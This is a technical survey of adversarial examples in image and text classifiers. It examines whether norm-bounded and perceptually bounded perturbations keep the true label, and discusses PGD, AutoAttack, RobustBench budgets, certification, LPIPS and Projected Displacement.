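# Human labels as ground truth for adversarial examples: deciding when a changed input still means the same thing

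## What an adversarial example is and why it needs a true label

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while the right answer stays the same. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, sketch a network that labels the photograph correctly, then labels it a wombat after an attacker adds almost invisible noise. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, also introduce the subject with a panda and with two pictures that look identical to the eye. The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when groups led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently showed how to find such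 inputs by optimisation.

Running the model shows that its answer changed, but not that the new answer is wrong. To know whether it is wrong, somebody has to know the right answer for the altered photograph. The dataset has a label only for the original, because the attacker computed the altered version afterwards.

### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

A classifier is a function f that gives each input x one label from a fixed list. A perturbation δ is the change an attacker makes, so the altered input is x + δ. The threat model states what the attacker may do, and in most work on images it amounts to a limit on the size of δ. That limit is the budget, ε. (A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. In the "white-box" setting, which the main benchmarks use, the attacker knows the whole model.)

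Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an input with one of three norms. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that changed. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

Take a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, here on a scale from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Suppose the attacker moves every number by 8 steps. Then:

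- ℓ0 = 3,072
- ℓ∞ = 8/255 ≈ 0.031
- ℓ2 = √3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for comparing defences, uses budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for these images. The perturbation above just fits the ℓ∞ budget but is about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. Conversely, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change a single number by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget permits. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so whether a change counts as "small" depends on the norm.

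Attackers usually search inside the budget by following the gradient. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presented as the strongest gradient-based attack. PGD starts at or near the original image and calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the model's loss, which measures how badly the model's scores fit a given label. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the result back inside the budget if the step went too far, and repeats.

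PGD can miss adversarial examples and make a weak model look strong, partly because its step size is fixed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore combined four attacks into AutoAttack: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and one that uses only the model's outputs. For all but two of the more than 50 published models tested, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. AutoAttack is now the usual test of adversarial robustness.

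On the defending side, adversarial training means training the model on attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts,

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, S for the set of permitted perturbations, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner part is the attacker looking for the worst δ. The outer part is the trainer adjusting the model against it. The letter to watch is y, the label of the *original* input. Whatever the attacker does to x inside S, the trainer goes on telling the model that the answer is y. NIST describes the same procedure as inserting adversarial examples "with their correct labels", and in practice "correct" means the old one.

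Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains the kind that needs the least computation, which uses networks whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate L as the input changes. Dividing the gap between the highest and second-highest scores by √2 × L gives an ℓ2 distance within which the top class stays the same. With L = 1, a gap of about 0.71 is enough to certify an input at the leaderboard's budget of 0.5.

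Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs to which a model still gives the original label when the attacker uses the full budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more inputs, and certificates give a lower bound. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against PGD in 2017. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the best of 98 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard now reaches 75.28% against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The same model gets 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model.

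### What the model's answer is compared with

All of these figures measure agreement with y. We can say that a model made an *error* on x + δ only if we know the right answer for x + δ.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, make this explicit with a labelling oracle O, an idealised function that returns the true label of any input. O returns ⊥ for inputs with no valid label, such as a grey smear in a digit-recognition task. Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input x* that someone has constructed so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). This definition doesn't require an original image or a limit on the distance from one.

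Hardly anyone uses that definition, because nobody has O. Tramèr and colleagues approximate O by showing an image to several people and accepting a label if more than 70% of them agree, which is slow and costs money. Researchers usually use a computer to check instead that the model's answer changed, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), and that the perturbation stayed within the budget, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This substitute relies on the assumption that O(x + δ) = O(x) for every permitted δ.

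Authors differ in where they put this assumption. Petersen and Zech write it into the definition. They use a ground-truth classifier g, which they interpret as how a human would classify the data. It takes the values 1 and −1 for two classes and 0 for nonsense, and they require g(x)g(x′) > 0. The product is positive only if both inputs belong to the same real class, so changing the panda into a wombat or into static does not produce an adversarial example. They also point out that g must cover inputs the data source would never produce, such as a panda under computed noise, which a person can still label. Croce and colleagues put the assumption in the choice of budget. They take thresholds from earlier work, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" for every ordinary input. These thresholds are set once for a whole collection of images, and nobody checks the assumption for each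 image.

If the assumption fails, the score no longer matches the truth. In the table, y is the original label and z is some other class.

| Model's answer on x + δ | Oracle's answer on x + δ | Scored against y | Scored against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | y | right | right |
| z | y | wrong | wrong |
| y | z | right | wrong |
| z | z | wrong | right |
| y | ⊥ | right | no right answer exists |
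| z | ⊥ | wrong | no right answer exists |

A model that answers z where the oracle still answers y has met an adversarial example in the usual sense. The opposite failure, where the true label moves to z and the model stays at y, is an invariance-based adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues show one made from a handwritten 3: changing 20 pixels turns it into a 5, and a model that has learned to ignore changes of that size goes on answering "3". A benchmark would record that answer as a success. (They go on to argue for a trade-off between the two kinds of failure.)

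Robust accuracy can penalize a correct prediction, because it counts an input as a failure if *any* permitted δ moves the model away from y. Suppose a permitted perturbation of some image really does change its class. A model that matched the oracle everywhere would change its prediction too, and the image would count as a failure. To score 100%, a model would have to misclassify the perturbed image. The formula alone doesn't rule out such cases, and how often they occur at the budgets people use is an empirical question.

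Certificates don't help either. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate rules out a change of answer near x but doesn't show that the answer was right to begin with. A model that mislabels x by a wide margin can therefore earn a certificate for repeating the same mistake on every input within the certified distance. Certifying correctness would require having the ground truth when the model runs, and they see no current method that comes close.

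The same condition applies in work on language. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) states it in terms of the "should-be" output, the answer the model ought to give. If an edit changes that output along with the model's answer, the attack has lost its purpose.

### Three meanings of "semantically small"

Tramèr and colleagues describe the ordinary adversarial example as a semantically small change. The phrase is common, and it can stand for at least three claims:

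- *Nobody notices the change.* This is a claim about detection, and it depends on whether the viewer has the original for comparison.
- *The label is the same.* This depends on the task. An edit that turns a goldfinch into a sparrow changes the label if the classes are species and leaves it alone if the classes are "bird" and "fish".
- *The meaning is the same.* The altered input shows or says what the original did, whatever anyone wants to classify.

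For the panda, there was little reason to separate them. A viewer who can't tell two pictures apart side by side has no grounds for giving them different labels. The reverse doesn't hold, since two pictures can look different and still deserve the same label. The inference also depends on the side-by-side comparison, because a reader who never saw the original can miss a change that alters the meaning.

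Tramèr and colleagues take a photograph of a goldfinch from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and alter it in two ways with the same ℓ2 size, 19. One version has a pineapple where the bird was, and the other has random noise all over. Only the pineapple changes the content and the label, though a viewer would probably notice the noise too. On an image of 224×224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the noise comes to about 12 of the 255 steps per value. A distance of 19 is also roughly three times the largest ℓ2 distance that the leaderboard's ImageNet budget (4/255 in ℓ∞) allows at that image size. The pair is therefore good evidence that ℓ2 distance does not track content, but weak evidence on whether the budgets in use are too large.

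*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" as an example and, separately, imagines a classifier that sorts passages into Early Modern and Modern English. If that classifier is applied to Shakespeare's line, changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, but the correct label is still Early Modern, and a reader who doesn't know the sonnet will suspect nothing. Changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" preserves the meaning, though most readers will suspect tampering. The paper's own example for the classifier is a passage in which "wherefore" replaces "why". The two words mean the same thing, but the swap may change the correct label from Modern to Early Modern.

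That last case is unusual, as Morris and colleagues say. For most tasks, keeping the meaning reliably keeps the label, which is why so many attacks on text try to preserve meaning. Preserving meaning is also stricter than preserving the label, since many edits change what a film review says without changing whether the reviewer liked the film. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, define preserving meaning as a relation between the inputs x and x′ and preserving the label as a relation between the answers y and y′, and note that an edit that changes the meaning may or may not change the label.

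The distinction is harder to ignore in text than in images because, as Morris and colleagues observe, two different strings are never indistinguishable. An altered text therefore can't be assumed to keep its label on the grounds that nobody can see the change. Even a small edit can change the meaning. *Fall of Giants* (2021) gives the pair "I hate you" and "I ate you", which differ by one letter. Researchers who test attacks on people have therefore begun to ask separate questions. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), "validity" concerns whether participants give the altered text its original label, and "naturalness" concerns whether they suspect an alteration. Translation has no short list of labels to preserve, so attacks have to be judged by meaning. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) proposes that an attack should keep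 the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the output.

Researchers disagree about which of these conditions to impose and about who or what should check it. Some fix a norm and a budget small enough that the label should hold for every input. Croce and colleagues, who take this approach, call this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient. Others instead limit a perceptual distance designed or trained to match human judgements of similarity. Others show each altered input to people and use their answer as a proxy for O(x + δ). Still others start from the attacker's situation. For example, Morris and colleagues adapt a case from Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which people who download a pirated PDF know that the uploader has altered it but do not mind as long as they can read it.

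## The case for a fixed limit on the distance between inputs

Researchers who fix a norm and a budget in advance argue that "small changes should not fool the model" must be made exact before anyone can test it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, makes this argument at length. These researchers rarely claim that distance measures meaning.

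Carlini and colleagues wrote their guide after researchers had repeatedly published defences that others then broke. Defending a model means claiming that no attack works, and they point out that without a threat model such a claim is often either trivial or impossible to falsify. It is trivial if the attacker may do anything, including replacing the image with a different one. It is impossible if the defender can dismiss any successful attack as too large a change because nobody has set a limit. In the guide's example, the defender claims that the model withstands ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5. A misclassified image at distance 1.4 would disprove that claim, while one at distance 3 would not, though it may still be worth publishing.

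### What an exact limit makes possible

An exact limit gives the trainer a defined set of perturbations to optimise against. In the nested formula of Mądry and colleagues, a computer has to search the set S of permitted perturbations, and with the ℓ∞ norm it can stay inside S by clipping each pixel value. If the loss is small everywhere in S, no permitted attack succeeds, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas training against a list of known attacks doesn't guarantee this.

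A fixed limit also removes the need for people to label the changed inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare adversarial training to active learning, in which a model requests labels for new inputs. Here a "heuristic labeler" replaces the human and copies the label of a nearby point. People probably could not do this at the scale of current training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best CIFAR-10 model on 300 million synthetic images, with ten attack steps for each image. Certification also depends on an exact limit, because a proof has to cover every permitted input and people can judge only the inputs they see.

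A shared limit lets readers compare papers. Croce and colleagues rerun the same attack with the same distance limit on every model submitted to RobustBench, independently of the people who built it. The comparison leaves out some kinds of defence, such as models that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because standard attacks are unreliable on them.

A fixed limit is still unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-limited threat model "highly limited", but defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that a model that withstands small ℓ∞ changes may still fail against a real attacker, but one that doesn't withstand them will "almost certainly" fail. This is a judgement about typical cases, and it assumes that the real attacker can make those small changes. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone who puts a sticker on a road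 sign can't. Carlini and colleagues also note that researchers often assume direct access to the input without saying so.

The guide's second reason to search for the worst case applies even when there is no real attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a test of a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an adversary who deliberately looks for it may find it. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, considers the bounded setting "somewhat contrived" and misleading, but still grants that it has been useful.

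### Where 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255 came from

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks, set no budget, or fixed limit, on the size of a change. It started from the premise that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image", though it later says more cautiously that imperceptibly tiny changes do not normally change the class. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label and reported its size. For 64 ImageNet pictures, the average change, as a root mean square over the pixel values, was 0.0065, or less than 2 of the 255 steps in pixel brightness. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 grey pixels, the averages ran from 0.058 to 0.14, depending on the model. Searching for the smallest change that works doesn't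 require a budget, but researchers need one when they want to count the errors caused by attacks of a fixed size.

Goodfellow and colleagues did that a year later and argued for the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel value, so they discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. If every value changes by less than that, a classifier's answer should not change. This argument doesn't depend on any claim about human vision, but it justifies only very small limits. Their well-known panda example, from ImageNet, used ε = 0.007, which they say corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding.

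On MNIST they used 0.25, which is about 64 steps, and gave a different reason. In a footnote, they argue that each MNIST pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes "within a range of width 0.5", and that people read such images without difficulty. The claim about classifiers is easy to check. If ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, then after a change of 0.25 every ink pixel is still at least 0.75 and every blank pixel at most 0.25, so rounding each value recovers the original digit. The same holds for any budget below 0.5, including 0.3. Beyond 0.5 the attacker can turn the whole image a uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues remark about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at 0.7. This argument supports a large budget on MNIST, but it shows only that the altered image still contains the original digit, not that a person would read it the same way.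 It also doesn't carry over to photographs, where intermediate values matter.

The usual limits, 0.3 for MNIST and 8 of 255 steps for CIFAR-10, come from Mądry and colleagues in 2017. They write that the permitted set should capture perceptual similarity, and they call the ℓ∞ ball a natural choice that others had studied. They don't argue for either number, and they leave more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. The MNIST limit allows changes that are not visually small. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the same model at limits from 0.1 to 1.0. Training failed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because the distortion is "clearly perceptible" by then.

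After that, 8/255 spread by imitation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential paper on broken defences, treats images with a small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distortion as visually identical and expresses ℓ∞ distances on a scale where 0.031 is about 8/255. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls 8/255 "the standard perturbation budget". *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses it by default.

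Researchers took longer to settle on a limit for ImageNet. Early tests used anything from 2 to 32 steps, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Croce and colleagues fixed 4/255 for their leaderboard in 2020, relying on earlier work as they did for their other budgets. The papers from 2013, 2014 and 2017 that began this line of work report no experiment in which people labelled images at the chosen budget.

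### How far apart the classes are

The best empirical support came after the budgets were in use. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close images of different classes come to one another. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using exact search in the ℓ∞ norm. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

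If two images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, no altered image is within ε of both, so the rule "keep the old label" never assigns two labels to the same altered image.

| Dataset | Customary ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
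| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues compared the distances with smaller budgets for two of the collections, 0.1 for MNIST and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet. The table uses the usual budgets, and the classes are still far enough apart, though on MNIST the margin is less than a quarter. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, two of which are the same picture with different labels and one of which is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had three duplicated pairs and two noisy pictures.

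If the classes are more than 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly robust to changes of at most r. It gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. When an attacker moves an image x of class y by at most r, the altered image is at most r from class y, because x belongs to y. It is more than r from every other class, because x was more than 2r from them. The classifier therefore still outputs y. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows how to build such a classifier as a two-layer network with certified robustness. The number of hidden units grows with the number of images, so the network more or less memorises the dataset.

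Defenders of norm limits can use this to answer the complaint that the task is impossible. If the permitted regions around a cat and a dog overlapped, no model could score 100%. They don't overlap in these datasets, so Yang and colleagues blame the training methods for low scores. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached about 93% robust accuracy on the training images and 43.5% on the test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, to a related method raised its robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. However, a robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that, even for well-separated data, the number of examples needed for robustness can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions, though accuracy alone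 doesn't require this growth.

Separation is much weaker evidence about the true label of an altered image. It establishes only that no two images in the dataset with different labels are within the budget of each other, and x + δ is almost never in the dataset. The nearest-class rule assigns x + δ the label y by construction, but the labelling oracle might not. An altered 3 that looks like a 5 need not be close to any of the 5s in MNIST, so it could be within the budget of the original 3 without changing any number in the table.

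Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns the whole distribution that images come from, but their measurements cover only a sample of it. They say that the theorem and measurements together do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. Some dogs may look like cats, but the standard datasets are clean and mostly leave such pictures out. The distances between test and training images do suggest that close pairs are rare among images of the kind these datasets contain, which is a reason to expect that high scores on the test sets are achievable.

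An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 means only that the two images differ by 54 of 255 steps in at least one of their 3,072 values. Two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by that much somewhere, so some of the separation probably reflects the number of pixels and has little to do with the classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that an image could be far from every other class and also far from the other members of its own. Around such an image, the data don't show where one class ends and the next begins.

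### The defence and the scores today

The documentation that Croce and colleagues now publish with the leaderboard's software includes the question "Why is Lp-robustness still interesting?" Their answer includes security, but also transfer learning (reusing a trained model for a new task), models that are easier to interpret, better generalisation, and robustness to kinds of perturbation absent from training. They cite works from 2018 to 2020 in support. Most of these benefits would remain even if some permitted perturbations turned out to change the label, since a model can be useful for transfer even if a few of its training labels were wrong.

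The same documentation shows that robustness to small changes does not always carry over to other kinds of change. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended model got 74.4% right, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Croce and colleagues add that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their table ranks the model of Bartoldson and colleagues first, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The second model has 73.10% robust accuracy in the table but 75.28% in Bunzel, probably because Bunzel gives accuracy under AutoAttack alone, while the table gives the lowest accuracy that any evaluation has found. For a 2021 model with both figures on record, the table gives the lower one. An undefended model scores 0.00%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best entry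 reaches 59.68%.

Progress on the CIFAR-10 table has been steady but slow, from 59.53% for a 2019 model to 65.87% for one from 2020, 70.69% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no model on it newer than 2024. Robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. The average robust model on the table is 12 points behind the best undefended model, and 7.6 points behind an undefended model of the same or a similar architecture.

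Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs. They predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90% as models and datasets grow. They estimate that people also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some of those images no longer fit their original label.

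## The case for a distance fitted to human perception

Researchers can accept the argument for a computable limit and still object to measuring distance with a norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, calls the norm ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A norm can understate or overstate how different two images look to a person. Blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but moves it only a small ℓ2 distance from the original, while shifting it sideways by a pixel can change thousands of values without a viewer noticing. The proposal is to keep the limit but replace the norm with a distance that agrees better with human judgement.

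### How LPIPS compares two images

The most widely used of these distances is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It relies on a neural network that has already learned some other task, usually classifying ImageNet photographs. The calculation has four steps:

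1. Pass both images through the network and record what each layer l produces, which is a grid of H × W positions with a list of numbers, one per "channel", at each position.
2. Scale each list to length 1, so that only the pattern across channels matters and not its overall strength.
3. Subtract one image's scaled lists from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the results, add them up over channels, average over positions and add up over layers.

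As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{hw} − ŷ^l_{0,hw}) ‖₂²,

where ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled lists for the two images, w_l holds the weights for layer l, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

The weights were fitted to human choices. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw a patch of 64×64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. They made some 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds for each. For each training example, a small extra network predicted the workers' choice from the two versions' distances to the original, and training adjusted the weights to improve the prediction. For VGG, one of the networks they used, Zhang and colleagues fitted 1,472 weights, one per channel, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

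People often disagree on this task, so a measure is scored by the share of individual judgements it matches. If four of five workers prefer one patch, choosing that patch scores 80%. Guessing would score 50% on average, and a typical person scores 73.9%. Three classification networks, before any fitting to the workers' choices, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. The ℓ2 distance scored 63.2%, and SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity, scored 63.1%. The best network closes a little over half the gap between ℓ2 and a typical person.

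Networks trained on visual tasks already showed most of the agreement with people, while networks with random weights agreed much less. Fitting the weights to human choices added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points to the three networks' scores on the outputs of real image-processing programs, and retraining a whole network on those choices did worse than fitting the weights alone. Calling LPIPS "fitted to human perception" therefore somewhat overstates the role of human judgements.

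Zhang and colleagues also chose small patches to keep the judgements on low-level appearance and reduce the influence of what a picture shows. They note that similarity can depend on what the viewer is attending to, as when judging whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. As a check, they ran a second test with a definite right answer. People saw two patches in quick succession and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on one test generally did well on the other (a correlation of 0.93). People judged only appearance in both tests and never said what a patch showed.

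### A budget in perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, turned LPIPS into a threat model. They start from an ideal: a true perceptual distance d\*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε\* below which nobody can tell them apart. An attacker may make any change that stays below the threshold. Nobody can compute d\*, so Laidlaw and colleagues substitute a version of LPIPS. In their neural perceptual threat model, an attack on an image x with label y succeeds if it finds an image x̃ with

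f(x̃) ≠ y and d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε,

where φ(x) is the list of all the scaled activations for x. They leave out the weights learned from people, which saves them from needing a set of human judgements. They also take a square root that the 2018 formula lacks, so a budget of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 in that formula with every weight set to 1. Values of "LPIPS" from different papers are not always comparable.

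As with the panda, this approach keeps the original label because nobody can see the change, which works only while the perturbation budget stays close to the threshold of visibility.

Searching inside this budget is harder than searching inside a norm budget, because clipping pixel values no longer keeps an image within it. The stronger of the paper's two attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), maximises the model's error minus a penalty, λ × max(0, d(x, x̃) − ε), which is zero inside the budget and grows outside it. If the result is outside, the attack multiplies λ by ten and tries again, up to five times in all. If the final image is still outside, the attack moves it back inside. Perceptual adversarial training uses the nested formula of Mądry and colleagues, with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε as the permitted set and a version of LPA that needs less computation as the attacker. The distance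 can come from a separate, fixed network or from the classifier itself, in which case the set of images within ε changes during training.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested whether their distance matches what people notice. They used seven kinds of attack at three strengths each: ℓ2, ℓ∞, changes to the image's JPEG compression, spatial warping, recolouring, and their own two perceptual attacks. A Mechanical Turk worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and the other image for a second, then said whether the images were the same or different. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs and measured each attack's perceptibility as the share of "different" answers. When the two images were identical, workers said "different" only 4.1% of the time.

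Perceptibility correlated with LPIPS at r = 0.94 when the distance came from AlexNet, an early image classifier and the best of the networks they tried. The ℓ2 distance did worse than even an untrained network. This is good evidence that LPIPS puts very different kinds of change on roughly one scale, which norms fail to do. It helps that two of the seven attacks search for errors within an LPIPS budget, since a badly flawed measure would probably have shown up there. (*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) also found, on a different task, that LPIPS and people ranked models similarly.)

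However, the correlation is between averages (at most 21), whereas a budget applies to single images. Two images at the same LPIPS distance from their originals could have changes that differ considerably in visibility without lowering the correlation much. The workers also never labeled the images. The study therefore supports LPIPS as a measure of how noticeable a change is, but it is evidence about labels only if we assume that a change nobody can see leaves the label the same.

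The training method worked as its designers hoped. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. "All five" is the share of images that a model gets right under every one of the five non-perceptual attacks.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | Spatial warping | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
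| Against ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual (own network) | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training more than doubled the score against all five attacks without using any of them in training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 27.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best model trained on all the test attacks, which took about four times as long to train. However, perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered images and against ℓ∞ attacks alone. Even the best model is far from withstanding the full perceptual budget, as the last column shows. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that this kind of training is limited against unseen attacks, and that methods which clean the image before classifying it generalise better.

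### Perceptual distance in recent work

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use perceptual distance alongside a norm, without using it as the budget. *DASH* (2025) combines existing norm-based attacks and learns how much to use each one to fool the model with as little perceptual distortion as possible. Others set an ℓ∞ budget and report LPIPS afterwards. *RAID* (2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at a budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255.

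These values are hard to interpret without reference points, and *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) provides two. Its attacks at 8/255, the usual budget, have an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the same images as high-quality JPEGs gives 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing gives 0.074. By this measure, the attacks change an image about as much as a trivial crop, although a minority of them are visible on close inspection.

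None of this establishes an LPIPS threshold below which a change is safe. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) warns that a lower value supports a claim of lower measured distortion, not that people can't see the change, and *RAID* gives the same warning. Calling an LPIPS of 0.09 safe would require showing people images at that distance.

### Measuring movement towards other classes

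A budget based on visibility rules out many changes that are obvious but harmless. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rose hip photograph that stays recognisable even when noise, motion blur or stronger colours change a pixel value by as much as 240/255. A different change of the same ℓ∞ size turns it into an image of another class. Their alternative, Projected Displacement, measures how far a change moves the image towards other classes.

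They call a direction u (a vector of length 1) *unsafe* at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The exact threat of a perturbation δ is

d\*(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g\*(x, u).

Here ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u, and g\*(x, u) is the distance from x to the point where the label first changes in that direction. Any δ with a threat of at most 1 leaves the label the same, because a δ that changed the label would itself point in an unsafe direction and go past the point of change, so the ratio would exceed 1. A classifier that always gave the true label would therefore score 100% at this threshold, but it would not be guaranteed to do so under a norm.

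The exact version requires knowing the true label of every possible image. In practice, Muthukumar and colleagues use labelled training images. For each class other than that of x, they pick 50 representative images x̃ and treat the direction from x to each of them as unsafe. They don't know where on the way the label changes, so they assume it happens halfway:

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all x̃, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂), with u = (x̃ − x) / ‖x̃ − x‖₂.

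Moving all the way to x̃ gives a threat of at least 2. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, there are 999 × 50 = 49,950 directions to check.

The threat is at most 1 when ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ ≤ ½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂² for every x̃, which is equivalent to ‖x + δ − x̃‖₂ ≥ ‖δ‖₂. The altered image must therefore be at least as close to the original as to any representative of another class, in ordinary ℓ2 distance. Strong random noise meets this condition because it moves an image away from the original without bringing it much closer to anything else.

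The true label thus comes from labels that the training images already had, and nobody looks at x + δ. When changing 20 pixels turns the handwritten 3 into a 5, this rule counts the change as safe unless some representative of another class lies closer to the altered digit than the original 3 does. The formula also has no equivalent of the oracle's "no valid label", so a low threat doesn't guarantee that a person could still recognise anything.

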